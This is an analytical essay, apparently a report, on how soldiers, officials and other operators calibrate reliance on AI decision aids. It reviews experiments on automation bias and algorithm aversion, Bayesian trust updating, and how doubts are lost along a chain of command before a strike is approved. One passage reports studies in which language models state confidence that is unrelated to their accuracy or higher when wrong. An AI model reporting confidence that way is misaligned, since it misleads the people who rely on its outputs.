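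Readers and models can be compared by how often a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50 percent. The models' internal confidence scored 75 to 78 percent, but participants who read the models' normal explanations scored only 59 to 60 percent. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the information about accuracy contained in the models' internal confidence.

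On the multiple-choice questions, participants also believed the models were more accurate than they were. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models got only 50 to 55 percent right, so anyone who expected ordinary performance would have guessed too high. Participants could also hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, probably because they lacked expertise rather than because of the choice of questions. When they overruled the model, they were right 33 percent of the time, whereas the model's answers to the same questions were right 39 percent of the time. A specialist reading about their own subject should do better.

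A second experiment varied the length and wording of the explanations. Long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) made participants more confident than short ones (24 to 34 words), which made them more confident than a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". The extra text did not help participants tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They scored 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent with bare statements.

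Participants gave lower estimates of the model's accuracy when it wrote that it was not sure. The researchers then kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, participants' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but the participants' own answers to the questions were no more accurate.

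Honest wording also requires a model whose confidence indicates how likely it is to be right, and newer results are discouraging. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that, on one task, the stated confidence of five out of six frontier models was either unrelated to whether an answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found models' confidence to be largely independent of accuracy. Models gave some wrong answers up to 60 percent confidence when the answers were their own, but close to zero when a user had proposed them. Steyvers and colleagues used internal probabilities, which may be more informative than a model's stated confidence, but operators rarely see them.

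Later experiments have tested related effects without repeating the original design. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four explanation conditions and found no evidence that they substantially changed how well participants' confidence matched their accuracy. But it measured participants' confidence in their own decisions, so the result doesn't contradict the finding about length. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of AI-written answers, one objectively better, and found that people did not always trust the better one. Some participants ignored the accompanying explanations because they felt they knew the topic.

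People who misjudge an AI system's output can make serious mistakes. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people working with an assistant called Theta answered 67 percent of questions correctly when Theta was right and 25 percent when it was wrong. They were slightly more confident in their answers when Theta was wrong, perhaps because the questions had intuitive but wrong answers.

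### An ideal rule for learning from experience

Checked cases are better evidence than fluent writing. Bayesian updating, the standard mathematical rule for revising a belief, shows how far they should move an operator. Express the starting belief as a number of imagined successes and failures, then add the real ones:

expected reliability = (imagined successes + cases right) ÷ (all imagined cases + all cases checked)

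Suppose an operator's starting belief is equivalent to having seen 18 successes and 2 failures, or 90 percent reliability. The operator checks ten outputs and finds seven right. The new expectation is (18 + 7) ÷ (20 + 10) = 25/30, or 83 percent. It stays above 70 percent because the starting belief counts as twenty cases and the operator has checked only ten. If the tool continues to be right 70 percent of the time, the expectation will fall to 75 percent after about 60 checked cases in all.

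Two operators can both start at 90 percent and learn at very different speeds:

| Starting belief of 90% | Imagined cases | After ten checked cases, seven right |
|---|---|---|
| A guess after one short demonstration | 2 | 73% |
| The operator in the example | 20 | 83% |
| Firm belief after years with a similar tool | 200 | 89% |

An operator's firm belief about a tool's reliability helps if it is based on evidence from the same tool in the same conditions, but mainly delays learning if the evidence came from a different product.

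### How real users learn

The students in the ship experiments were strongly influenced by the most recent case, whereas an ideal operator would give every checked case equal weight, whenever it happened. Their estimates moved towards the aid's true reliability but lagged behind it. Strickland and colleagues could identify a clear best model for 83 percent of participants. In each experimental group, the Bayesian model was best for at most 9 percent of these people, and a model with no learning was best for between 7 and 47 percent.

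The best model overall assumes that people keep two running estimates, one slow and one fast. After each case, each estimate moves by a fixed fraction of the surprise:

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. People report the slow estimate unless the two estimates are far apart, in which case they report the fast one. In the group whose aid was right 75 percent of the time throughout, *α* averaged 0.01 for the slow estimate and 0.44 for the fast one, and people switched when the gap exceeded 31 points. If someone with these values starts at 90 percent and sees one error, their slow estimate falls to 89 percent and their fast one to 50. The gap exceeds 31 points, so they report 50. After one success, the fast estimate rises to 72 percent, which brings the gap below 31 points, and they report 89. The Bayesian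 operator in the example would go from 90 percent to 86 after the error and stay at about 86 after the success.

Giving extra weight to recent cases is sometimes reasonable, because an update or a change in the weather can make old cases misleading. The formula for the ideal operator assumes that reliability never changes, but in most of the ship experiments the aid's reliability did change without warning. However, one error is weak evidence of such a change.

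Users also tend to react more strongly to failures than to successes. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a study of robots on construction tasks, a failure after a success cut participants' average trust by 19.5 points to 57.0, lower than before they had worked with the robot. Some asymmetry is reasonable, because a failure is more surprising to an operator who expects success. For the operator who starts at 18 successes and 2 failures, one more success raises the expected success rate by about half a percentage point, while one more failure lowers it by more than four.

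*Learning to Trust* (2026) supports this explanation. When an AI displayed too much confidence, participants' trust changed faster after errors (a learning rate of 0.46) than after successes (0.29). When the AI displayed too little confidence, successes were the surprising outcome, and trust changed faster after successes (0.51) than after errors (0.14).

Early cases can also have a lasting effect. Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw a correct suggestion first relied on the AI more, and showed more automation bias, than people who saw a wrong one first. An early error can therefore make users reluctant to rely on a good tool. It is unclear how this fits with the strong effect of recent cases in the ship experiments. The results may differ because the students learned the right answer after every ship, so they could soon check their first impressions.

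*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the AI's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82 to 46 percent. The ten early successes may have contributed to these drops, though they would raise the ideal operator's expectation of reliability only from 90 to 93 percent. The design does not isolate their effect, since all the readers saw them.

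Correcting a tool can also change how accurate it seems. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, gave people a simulated object detector. Those who adjusted the boxes around objects judged it less accurate than did those who only marked its labels right or wrong. Both groups thought it got worse over time, although its accuracy stayed constant. In two similar experiments with a text classifier, participants thought the classifier had improved when it hadn't. An analyst who corrects Maven's yellow boxes all day might come to underrate Maven's accuracy.

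### Tools that are nearly always right

Researchers call it complacency when an operator who should be monitoring a system checks it too seldom and misses failures. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, this is more likely with highly reliable systems. People detected more failures when reliability was lower, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, gives attention the central role in both complacency and automation bias.

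Operators can become complacent even when they judge a tool's reliability correctly. An operator who knows a tool is right 99 percent of the time will check about a hundred outputs to find one error, and may reasonably decide to spend the time on something else. The risk is that the operator's attention falls faster than the tool's error rate. In an invented example, a tool is right 90 percent of the time and its operator catches eight errors in ten, so two errors per hundred outputs get through. If an upgrade raises accuracy to 97 percent but the operator, now bored, catches only two errors in ten, 2.4 per hundred get through, and the operator and tool together perform slightly worse than before the upgrade.

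Less checking also means less evidence. An operator who has stopped looking will be slow to notice if the tool's reliability drops.

### Workload and time pressure

Busy operators have less time to check. An operator who has 200 labels to review in an eight-hour shift, and needs ten minutes to check one against a second source, can check at most 48 and must accept or reject the rest on appearance. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* found that people asked for automated help more often on difficult tasks and were more influenced by it, which did harm when the help was unreliable.

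Whether workload itself causes automation bias is less clear. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies of people who could have checked the automation's output. It found the bias even in people with a single task, usually diagnosis, when the output was hard to verify. The prevailing view had been that the bias appears only when people handle several tasks. The review suggested that mental load was the common factor in both settings. But in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that warns clinicians of prescribing errors, neither more complex tasks nor interruptions affected the number of automation-bias errors. Giving operators fewer cases may therefore achieve little if each case remains just as hard to check.

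### When errors never come to light

Even diligent operators can learn only from errors that someone discovers. A strike may destroy the evidence of what was in a building, and a site that analysts dismissed as harmless may never be revisited. An intelligence assessment may concern an intention that the other side never acts on or reveals.

Suppose a tool is right 70 percent of the time, only three errors in ten ever come to light, and the operator assumes that every other output was right. Out of 100 outputs, 30 are wrong, but the operator hears about nine of them:

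apparent reliability = 1 − (0.30 × 0.30) = 91%

The operator's estimate of 91 percent leaves an expectation gap of +21 points, and more experience does not close it. After 10,000 outputs, the operator will be more certain of the same wrong estimate.

The same problem can stop a belief from changing when it should. The operator who began with 18 successes and 2 failures checked ten outputs, found three errors and lowered the expected success rate from 90 to 83 percent. If the operator had found only one of the three errors, they would have counted nine successes and one failure, and the expected rate would have stayed at 90 percent (27/30).

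Missing feedback can also make a tool look worse than it is, if people hear about failures more often than successes. In a benefits office, a claimant who is wrongly refused may appeal, but people rarely write in about a correct decision. Suppose the same tool is right in 70 of 100 cases, and staff learn of all 30 errors but get confirmation of only 35 correct outputs. If they count only the cases they hear about, they will conclude that the tool is right 54 percent of the time.

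### Blaming the wrong adviser

Sometimes operators learn that an operation went badly but not which decision or tool was responsible. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval strategy game. The player commands a carrier group with five aircraft. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, the player decides how many to send to defend the carrier and how many to attack the enemy's. Two AI advisers, DefenseAI and OffenseAI, recommend the numbers for defence and attack respectively. Players have 30 seconds for each decision, and its effects mix with those of later decisions before the final score appears. Thirty people played two practice games and six test games, and the analysis covers 26 of those people.

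Neither adviser was ideal. DefenseAI favoured launching defenders immediately and in a batch, although players scored best with late, gradual launches. The timing of the attack mattered less. After a bad game, players would usually have gained most by changing their defence.

Many players changed the attack instead. Among players who kept the same overall strategy after a bad game, early attackers made about 5.5 times as many timing changes as late attackers (p = 0.027). After good games, early attackers mostly kept their timing. Players also became more cautious in their overall strategy after heavy losses than after large wins (p = 0.043), but their caution did not differ significantly between mild losses and mild wins (p = 0.135). So players changed more after failure than after success, and often changed the wrong decision.

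The evidence that players blamed the wrong adviser is weaker. Parakh and Feigh infer blame from how people played. They asked players after every game how much they trusted each adviser, but did not analyse the answers. A player who attacks later may simply want to keep aircraft in reserve. The "best" defence was only the one that scored highest in these games, and the sample of 26 video-game players was small. The result suggests that a headquarters using several AI tools at once could also blame the wrong one, because working out which tool was at fault should be harder there than in the game.

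People can also blame the person using an AI without blaming the AI. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 participants evaluated a technician who worked with AI support. When the technician failed, participants trusted the technician less, but their trust in the AI did not change detectably. The study did not test whether the two effects differed, so the AI may have lost some trust too. If military units react similarly, colleagues could lose confidence in an analyst who passes on a bad label but not in the software that produced it.

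## Evidence on over-reliance and under-reliance among soldiers and officials

Legal and ethical writing on military AI usually treats over-reliance as the more common mistake. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, complains that scholars have repeated this so often, and with so little evidence, that it may become conventional wisdom. Experiments with soldiers and cadets have mostly found under-reliance or no clear effect of the advice, but several of these experiments provide weaker evidence than their headline figures suggest. The most encouraging evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline.

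Counting cases of over-reliance and under-reliance can mislead, because the counts depend on how often the tool is right. Suppose an operator follows 80 percent of a tool's wrong outputs and rejects 10 percent of its right ones. If the tool is right 95 percent of the time, then over 100 cases the operator follows four wrong outputs and rejects nine or ten right ones, so under-reliance looks like the bigger problem. If an experimenter makes the tool wrong half the time, the same operator follows 40 wrong outputs and rejects five right ones, so over-reliance looks like the bigger problem. A fair comparison needs both the share of wrong outputs that people follow and the share of right outputs that they reject.

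### Aircraft identification by the public

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They practised on five aircraft, learning the right answer each time, then identified ten more under time pressure, with parts of the aircraft hidden. After most answers, an adviser offered an identification, and participants could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether they called the adviser an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still undergoing testing, and whether its identification was right.

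People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. After AI advice, the rate depended on a person's AI background, an index of how much they knew about AI, had heard about it and had used it. The estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 percent for those with a modest amount and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know a little about a subject to overestimate their understanding. In their account, beginners are somewhat averse to AI, people who know a little rely on it too much, and the most knowledgeable rely on it about the right amount.

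The rates alone don't support those labels. The most knowledgeable people changed their answers less often than beginners did, 16 percent of the time compared with 20 percent, so it is hard to see why the lower rate is good calibration if the higher one is aversion. The labels depend on whether the changes were improvements, and the appendix has some evidence on this. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of AI-prompted changes that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased. That supports the claim about knowledgeable users better than the curve does, though the top of the scale probably includes few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

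Participants were also poor at the task, getting an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right when guessing would have scored 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, and participants seem to have had some sense of this. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got them all right.

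### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They analyzed the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 percent. The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 percent of trials respectively. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias but no less prone to algorithm aversion, and that reducing one error does not automatically reduce the other.

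Cadets showed less automation bias than the public, but the percentages understate both rates because they include trials in which the AI's advice was right. They are shares of 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the public. The study had 236 cadets, each with five easier rounds, and provided AI advice in four of its nine experimental conditions, which should produce about 524 trials with advice, right and wrong together. The 516 must therefore include both kinds, and only about half of them involved wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent. A regression in the same study, limited to trials with wrong advice, gives nearly identical figures of 8.3 and 18.2 percent after adjusting for practice score, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex.

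The figures for rejecting correct advice have a worse problem. Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only if the participant changed their answer to match it, so a cadet who answered "enemy", saw that the algorithm had given the same answer and kept it apparently counted as rejecting correct advice. The totals make little sense otherwise. The study reports 229 rejections by cadets, nearly 90 percent of the roughly 258 trials with correct advice, yet cadets had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly. In most of those trials, the algorithm's advice probably matched the answer the cadet had already given.

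The table below uses the published numbers to make a rough correction. It assumes that half the advice was correct, that first answers were as accurate as they were during practice (77 percent for cadets and 52 percent for the public), and that nobody abandoned a right answer after the AI agreed with it.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with correct AI advice | 258 | 796 |
| Answer left unchanged (the study's "algorithm aversion") | 229 | 718 |
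| First answer already correct | 199 | 414 |
| Correct advice actually rejected | 30 | 304 |
| First answer wrong, so the advice could help | 59 | 382 |
| Share of helpful advice rejected | 51% | 80% |

On these assumptions, the cadets were much better than the public at accepting a correction. But if both groups' first answers were right 65 percent of the time in the test, the shares in the last row would be nearly the same, at 68 and 72 percent. The published counts are consistent with either result, so they do not show that cadets and the public were equally averse.

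Reducing one error need not reduce the other, whether or not this comparison holds. If operators only become more sceptical, over-reliance falls but under-reliance rises, because they also reject more correct outputs. To cut both errors, they have to become better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. A unit that measures only how often its people follow bad advice can't tell whether they have become more discerning or just more sceptical.

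The adviser was also right only about half the time on questions with two possible answers, which is about as good as guessing. Participants didn't know this, and they received no feedback after the practice rounds that could have shown them. Still, someone who ignored every recommendation would have done at least as well as someone who followed them all. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether cadets would rely enough on a good tool, though it is good evidence that they resist bad advice.

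Cadets changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 percent of trials) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6 percent). For the public, the description made almost no difference (11.7 and 11.4 percent). Overall switching rates in the study's summary statistics are about twice as high for both groups, so the contrast is more dependable than the exact rates. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' behaviour as a sign of justified confidence, and it is sensible to give more weight to a tested adviser. In this experiment, though, the adviser described as tested was no more accurate than the other. Cadets were responding to a claim about testing, and might respond just as readily to an exaggerated claim from a vendor.

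They also treated AI and human advisers almost alike, changing their answers in 6.5 percent of trials with an AI adviser and 6.1 percent with a human one. They may therefore have resisted bad advice more because they were confident in their own answers than because it came from an AI.

The cadets' better performance is harder to explain. Kahn and colleagues think that military and AI education may be responsible but acknowledge that they can't prove it, since they had no comparison group of cadets without that education. The cadets were also better at identifying aircraft, and five practice rounds give only a crude measure of that skill to adjust for. They were all volunteers from one American academy, whereas the public sample came from nine countries and was surveyed three years earlier, in 2022. Kahn and colleagues argue that the time gap matters little because identifying an aircraft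 does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is a fair point about identifying aircraft, but the experiment measured what people do with an AI's advice, and by 2025 many young people had used chatbots and caught them making mistakes, which few had done in 2022.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026) reports clearer signs of aversion to AI among serving personnel. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). According to Shereshevsky's summary, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it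 came from the AI system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

Calling this algorithm aversion implies that participants undervalued the system. The reported result compares how often participants approved targets from the system and from the officers, but it does not compare either approval rate with how often that source was right. If participants had good reason to think the officers were more reliable, approving fewer of the system's targets was appropriate.

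Even the larger gap at high collateral damage could come from well-calibrated people. Suppose participants expect the officers to be right 90 percent of the time and the system 80 percent (both figures are invented). They approve a strike when the probability *p* that the target is real, multiplied by the military value of hitting it, exceeds the weight they give to the expected civilian harm:

approve if *p* > civilian harm ÷ military value

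If the harm is half the value, the threshold is 50 percent, and participants approve targets from both the officers and the system. If the harm is 85 percent of the value, they approve only the officers' target. The ten-point difference in expected reliability therefore affects the decision only in the second, higher-stakes case. Whether that difference is a mistake depends on how accurate the officers and the system actually are.

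The comparison also does not rule out over-reliance on both sources. If participants had approved 80 percent of the officers' targets and 70 percent of the system's, when half of the targets in each group were mistaken, they would have trusted the software too much even though they preferred the human source.

The effect of extra detail is easier to interpret, because someone who can see the evidence has less need to judge a recommendation by its source. According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security, the second experiment showed three items of source data with each strike. Explanatory features also led to more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations, according to the abstract. That is more encouraging than higher approval alone, since approving more strikes is an improvement only if the targets are real. According to the same comment, men, political conservatives and people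 who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. None of those traits affects the system's accuracy, so approval must reflect a good deal besides expected reliability. Shereshevsky himself urges caution about a single study.

### Australian trainee officers

In an Australian experiment, each decision had a correct answer. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, put 81 trainee officers in the role of a gunner operating a remote weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone. The trainees could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those an image-recognition system produces, and some of these labels were wrong.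 The other clips had no labels.

The labels made no statistically significant difference. Wrong ones did not measurably mislead the trainees, and correct ones did not measurably help.

In one set of clips, trainees made many mistakes that correct labels could have helped prevent. The published estimates for the sharper footage, read as an ordinary logistic model, imply that trainees decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when the stranger carried a rifle, but only about 29 percent when the stranger carried a camera. They usually shot the person with the camera, and a label that correctly identified the objects on screen didn't noticeably stop them. In the other set, trainees were right about 95 percent of the time, so correct labels could add little.

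Dobos and colleagues offer two explanations, both of which seem plausible. They had told the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to disregard them altogether. People also tend to prefer what they can see for themselves. However, with only 81 participants, the estimates are imprecise, and the experiment may have missed a moderate effect of the labels.

### What US officers say they trust

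In October 2023, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges for *AI, trust, and the war room*. Each officer rated nine randomly generated, hypothetical AI systems that varied in nine respects, including purpose, precision, autonomy, regulation, and the numbers of civilians killed and soldiers saved. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Lushenko reports nearly one hundred usable responses and calls the group a convenience sample.

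On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.59 for systems of moderate precision and 0.70 for the most precise. It averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for those that shared control with a human. Civilian deaths had the largest effect. Going from the fewest to the most deaths lowered trust by 0.31, nearly three times the effect of going from moderate to maximum precision. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation.

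The officers were evidently rating more than accuracy. An officer could believe that a system identifies targets correctly 99 percent of the time and still distrust it because of the consequences of using it. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one thinks it will perform reliably, but the officers only rated how much they trusted each system. They had no advice to follow or reject, so their answers can't show over-reliance or under-reliance.

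A follow-up survey of nearly 500 officer cadets at American universities found that they trusted such systems more than the senior officers did. The cadets were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially those that contributed most to the mission. That willingness may be unwise, but a cadet who knows that a tool is wrong one time in five and accepts the risk still has an accurate expectation of its reliability.

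### Child-welfare screeners

Evidence from civilian agencies, unlike that from the military experiments, includes decisions that professionals made in their normal work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a risk tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20, based on the family's records. The score combines predictions of whether a child will be placed outside the home and whether someone will report the family again. If the placement score is 18 or higher, a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

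Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries had been returning zeros in place of real information about some families. Workers had therefore seen wrong scores, though most were close to the correct ones. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed markedly after the tool was introduced, so they weren't simply ignoring it. Of the groups discussed here, these workers came closest to calibrated reliance.

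Besides listening to the caller, they could look up the same family records from which the tool was supposed to calculate its score. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), a digest of AI research, credits this access with helping them make better-informed decisions. A worker who gave some weight to both the score and the records would depart from wrong scores more often than from correct ones, even without noticing the errors, because the records conflicted with those scores.

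The result may not carry over to other kinds of error. In this study, a score counts as wrong if it differs from what the model would have produced with correct inputs. Workers can sometimes spot these data errors in the file. The model could also give a misleading score to a family whose records were complete and correct, and a worker might then find no sign of the problem in the file. The workers' success is weak evidence about whether an analyst could catch a misidentified vehicle in a blurred image with no second source.

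Workers may depart from a score for reasons other than distrust. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that they also had to consider recent investigations, available staff and what the caller had told them. A worker could accept that a family was at high risk and still have a good reason not to open another investigation.

The Allegheny study compares past decisions, so unknown differences between the cases could have affected the result. *Better Together?*, a 2025 field experiment in child protection, avoids that weakness on a related question by randomly assigning households to have their risk scores available to workers or withheld. Families reported more than once stayed in the same group, which kept the two groups separate. When a score was available, a social worker looked it up and read it aloud to the team. This design can measure how access to scores affects decisions and children's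 outcomes. To measure over-reliance as well, researchers would need to know which scores were wrong and what workers did with them.

### Judges and risk scores

US judges vary widely in how often they follow risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to be rearrested or miss a court date if released before trial. Largely because of this variation, the studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues reviewed in 2020 found that the scores either had no effect on jailing or reduced it less sharply than supporters had expected. In one study, judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants than for white ones, a difference that an average across all defendants would conceal.

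Research on sentencing in Maryland found another asymmetry. As in Allegheny, the recommendations sometimes contained errors, although the errors in Maryland came from people rather than software. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient but discounted those that were mistakenly harsh.

### Why the findings differ

One possible explanation is that people lean towards whichever action seems safer, whether or not it matches the advice. The 25 pilots who shut down a healthy engine after a false fire alert were following the automation, but also guarding against a fire. The Israeli participants could avoid killing civilians by refusing the system's recommendation. The Australian trainees were protecting colleagues, and they often fired at a person with a camera regardless of the label. Nobody has tested this explanation across these settings, but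 it would explain apparent automation bias in one and apparent aversion in another, even if people regard machines the same way in both. It also suggests that an air-defence crew, for whom ignoring a real missile could be fatal, might follow a tool that they would resist when choosing buildings to bomb.

The type of task may also affect reliance. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that research on automation bias has mostly involved diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, such as whether an engine is on fire. Research on algorithm aversion has mostly involved predictions of what people will do, which are inevitably wrong some of the time. The military experiments fit this pattern only partly. Identifying an aircraft is diagnosis, yet the cadets showed little automation bias. Approving a strike requires both diagnosing the target and predicting the harm, which may help explain why the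 Israeli participants were more reluctant.

Skill and access to evidence explain some of the remaining differences. In the aircraft experiments, participants who did well in practice changed their answers less, and the Allegheny workers could consult the records. The radiologists in the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, even the very experienced ones, did much worse when the supposed AI suggestion was wrong. They may have found the images too ambiguous for a second look to settle the matter. The aircraft participants also gave their own answer before they saw any advice, which may have made them harder to sway, whether the advice was right or wrong.

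The cadets and the public received no feedback on the adviser, so their choices mostly reflect what they already believed about AI. An operator who starts out sceptical may stop checking after several hundred correct outputs, so someone who shows aversion in a short experiment could still be complacent six months later. The Allegheny workers had used their tool on real cases, which makes their result more informative about long-term use, at least in an office where staff can look up the file.

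The experiments also moved more slowly than recent military operations. The cadets judged ten aircraft and the Australian trainees watched 12 clips, and all of them knew researchers were studying their choices. Neither group faced anything like the 340 targets a day of the Iran campaign, or the conditions in Gaza, where press reports described approvals within seconds. Fatigue and hurry could make people follow advice they would question in an experiment.

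The aircraft experiments also do not measure errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that participants gave one answer and moved on in the rounds without advice. A cadet who confidently overrules a wrong label might still never look at parts of an image where the software has drawn no box.

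## What happens to expectations along the chain of command

The commander who approves a strike has usually not watched the AI tool at work. An operator may learn over several weeks that its labels are unreliable in fog, but the commander receives a conclusion that several people have passed along, losing some of the information needed to judge it at each step.

### From a yellow box to a "validated target"

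In a hypothetical case, a detector labels a shape under netting in a walled yard as a missile launcher, with a confidence score of 80 percent. An analyst wonders whether the shape is a crane lorry but accepts the label. A targeting cell looks up the yard in a database, which lists it as a missile depot, and a second analyst identifies the unit that uses it. A legal adviser reviews the file and a commander approves the strike.

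| Handover | What goes forward | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Detector to analyst | A labelled box on a map | The test conditions: testers measured the detector over desert, and the yard is in a wooded town |
| Analyst to targeting cell | "Launcher" | The 80 percent score and the doubt about the crane lorry |
| Targeting cell to legal adviser | "Launcher at missile depot" | The age of the database entry, which is two years old |
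| Legal adviser to commander | "Validated target" | Which facts came from software and which a person checked |

Nobody in this chain has lied. Part of a staff's job is to summarize, and a commander facing hundreds of targets a day could not read every file. In *Organizations*, first published in 1958, March and Simon (1993) call it uncertainty absorption when people draw a conclusion from evidence and pass on only the conclusion. The recipient can't easily correct it, so the analyst who dismissed the crane lorry may have more influence over the strike than the commander does.

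Doubts are especially likely to be lost on the way up the chain of command because they are unwelcome. *Can we talk?* (2021) surveyed staff at a large healthcare organisation to examine why subordinates are reluctant to give their supervisors bad news. In *From Ouagadougou to Cape Canaveral*, Peters tried to explain why engineers' worries about the space shuttle Challenger never reached the officials who decided to launch it. He compared large government organisations to a water system whose valves close one after another to contain a burst main.

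Commanders can also distort what they receive. Balis and O'Neill observe that some demand new intelligence when the first report doesn't fit their preconceptions. A language model makes this easier because it can give a different answer to the same question within seconds. Balis and O'Neill also note that the effects of higher-level decisions take longer to appear and are harder to trace to a cause. A general may therefore hold a mistaken expectation longer than an operator would.

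### Multiplying the steps

Suppose that the launcher detection has an 80 percent chance of being correct, the database entry a 90 percent chance of being current and the identification of the unit a 90 percent chance of being correct. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them are right is:

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.648, or about 65 percent

A commander who takes "validated target" to mean 95 percent has an expectation gap of about +30 points, even if everyone below them judged the reliability of their own step accurately. Averaging the three figures is an easy mistake to make, and it gives 87 percent.

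The 65 percent is the chance that the whole description is right. The yard could still be a lawful target without a launcher in it, and the figure does not account for who lives nearby. The calculation assumes that no step catches an earlier mistake. If the first analyst rejects half of the false detections and none of the true ones, 89 percent of the detections that go forward are correct, and the final figure rises to 72 percent.

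Errors at the three steps may not be independent. If the same difficult cases go wrong at every step, the chance that everything is right can be as high as 80 percent, the rate for the weakest step. If the errors never overlap, they affect 40 percent of cases and leave 60 percent fully correct. These limits hold only if the three rates are accurate for the conditions. Smoke over the yard might reduce the detection rate to 60 percent and the identification rate to 70 percent, which would lower the product of the three rates to 38 percent.

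Dependence between sources does more harm when a staff counts their agreement as confirmation. Suppose two detectors each raise a false alarm on 5 percent of harmless vehicles. If their errors are independent, both will flag only 0.25 percent of harmless vehicles. If they learned from the same images and make the same mistakes, both will flag close to 5 percent, nearly 20 times as many. The file lists two sources in either case. The database entry might even have come from an earlier run of the same detector, in which case the staff would be counting one detector as two sources.

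*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study from CETaS, the Alan Turing Institute's security centre, warns that errors can accumulate or interact in unforeseen ways when one model's output becomes another's input. It also warns that a biased model can steer the collection of new data towards data that fits its existing predictions, then assign higher confidence to its predictions on that data. The model's confidence score may therefore rise only because the model influenced which data were collected.

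### Expectations that come from above

Commanders and ministers also shape what the people below them expect. A contract may require a detector to find 90 percent of vehicles under agreed test conditions. Once the software passes, the programme office can truthfully report that it meets the requirement. By the time the figure reaches a unit, the unit may hear only that the software is "90 percent accurate", with no mention of the test conditions or false alarms.

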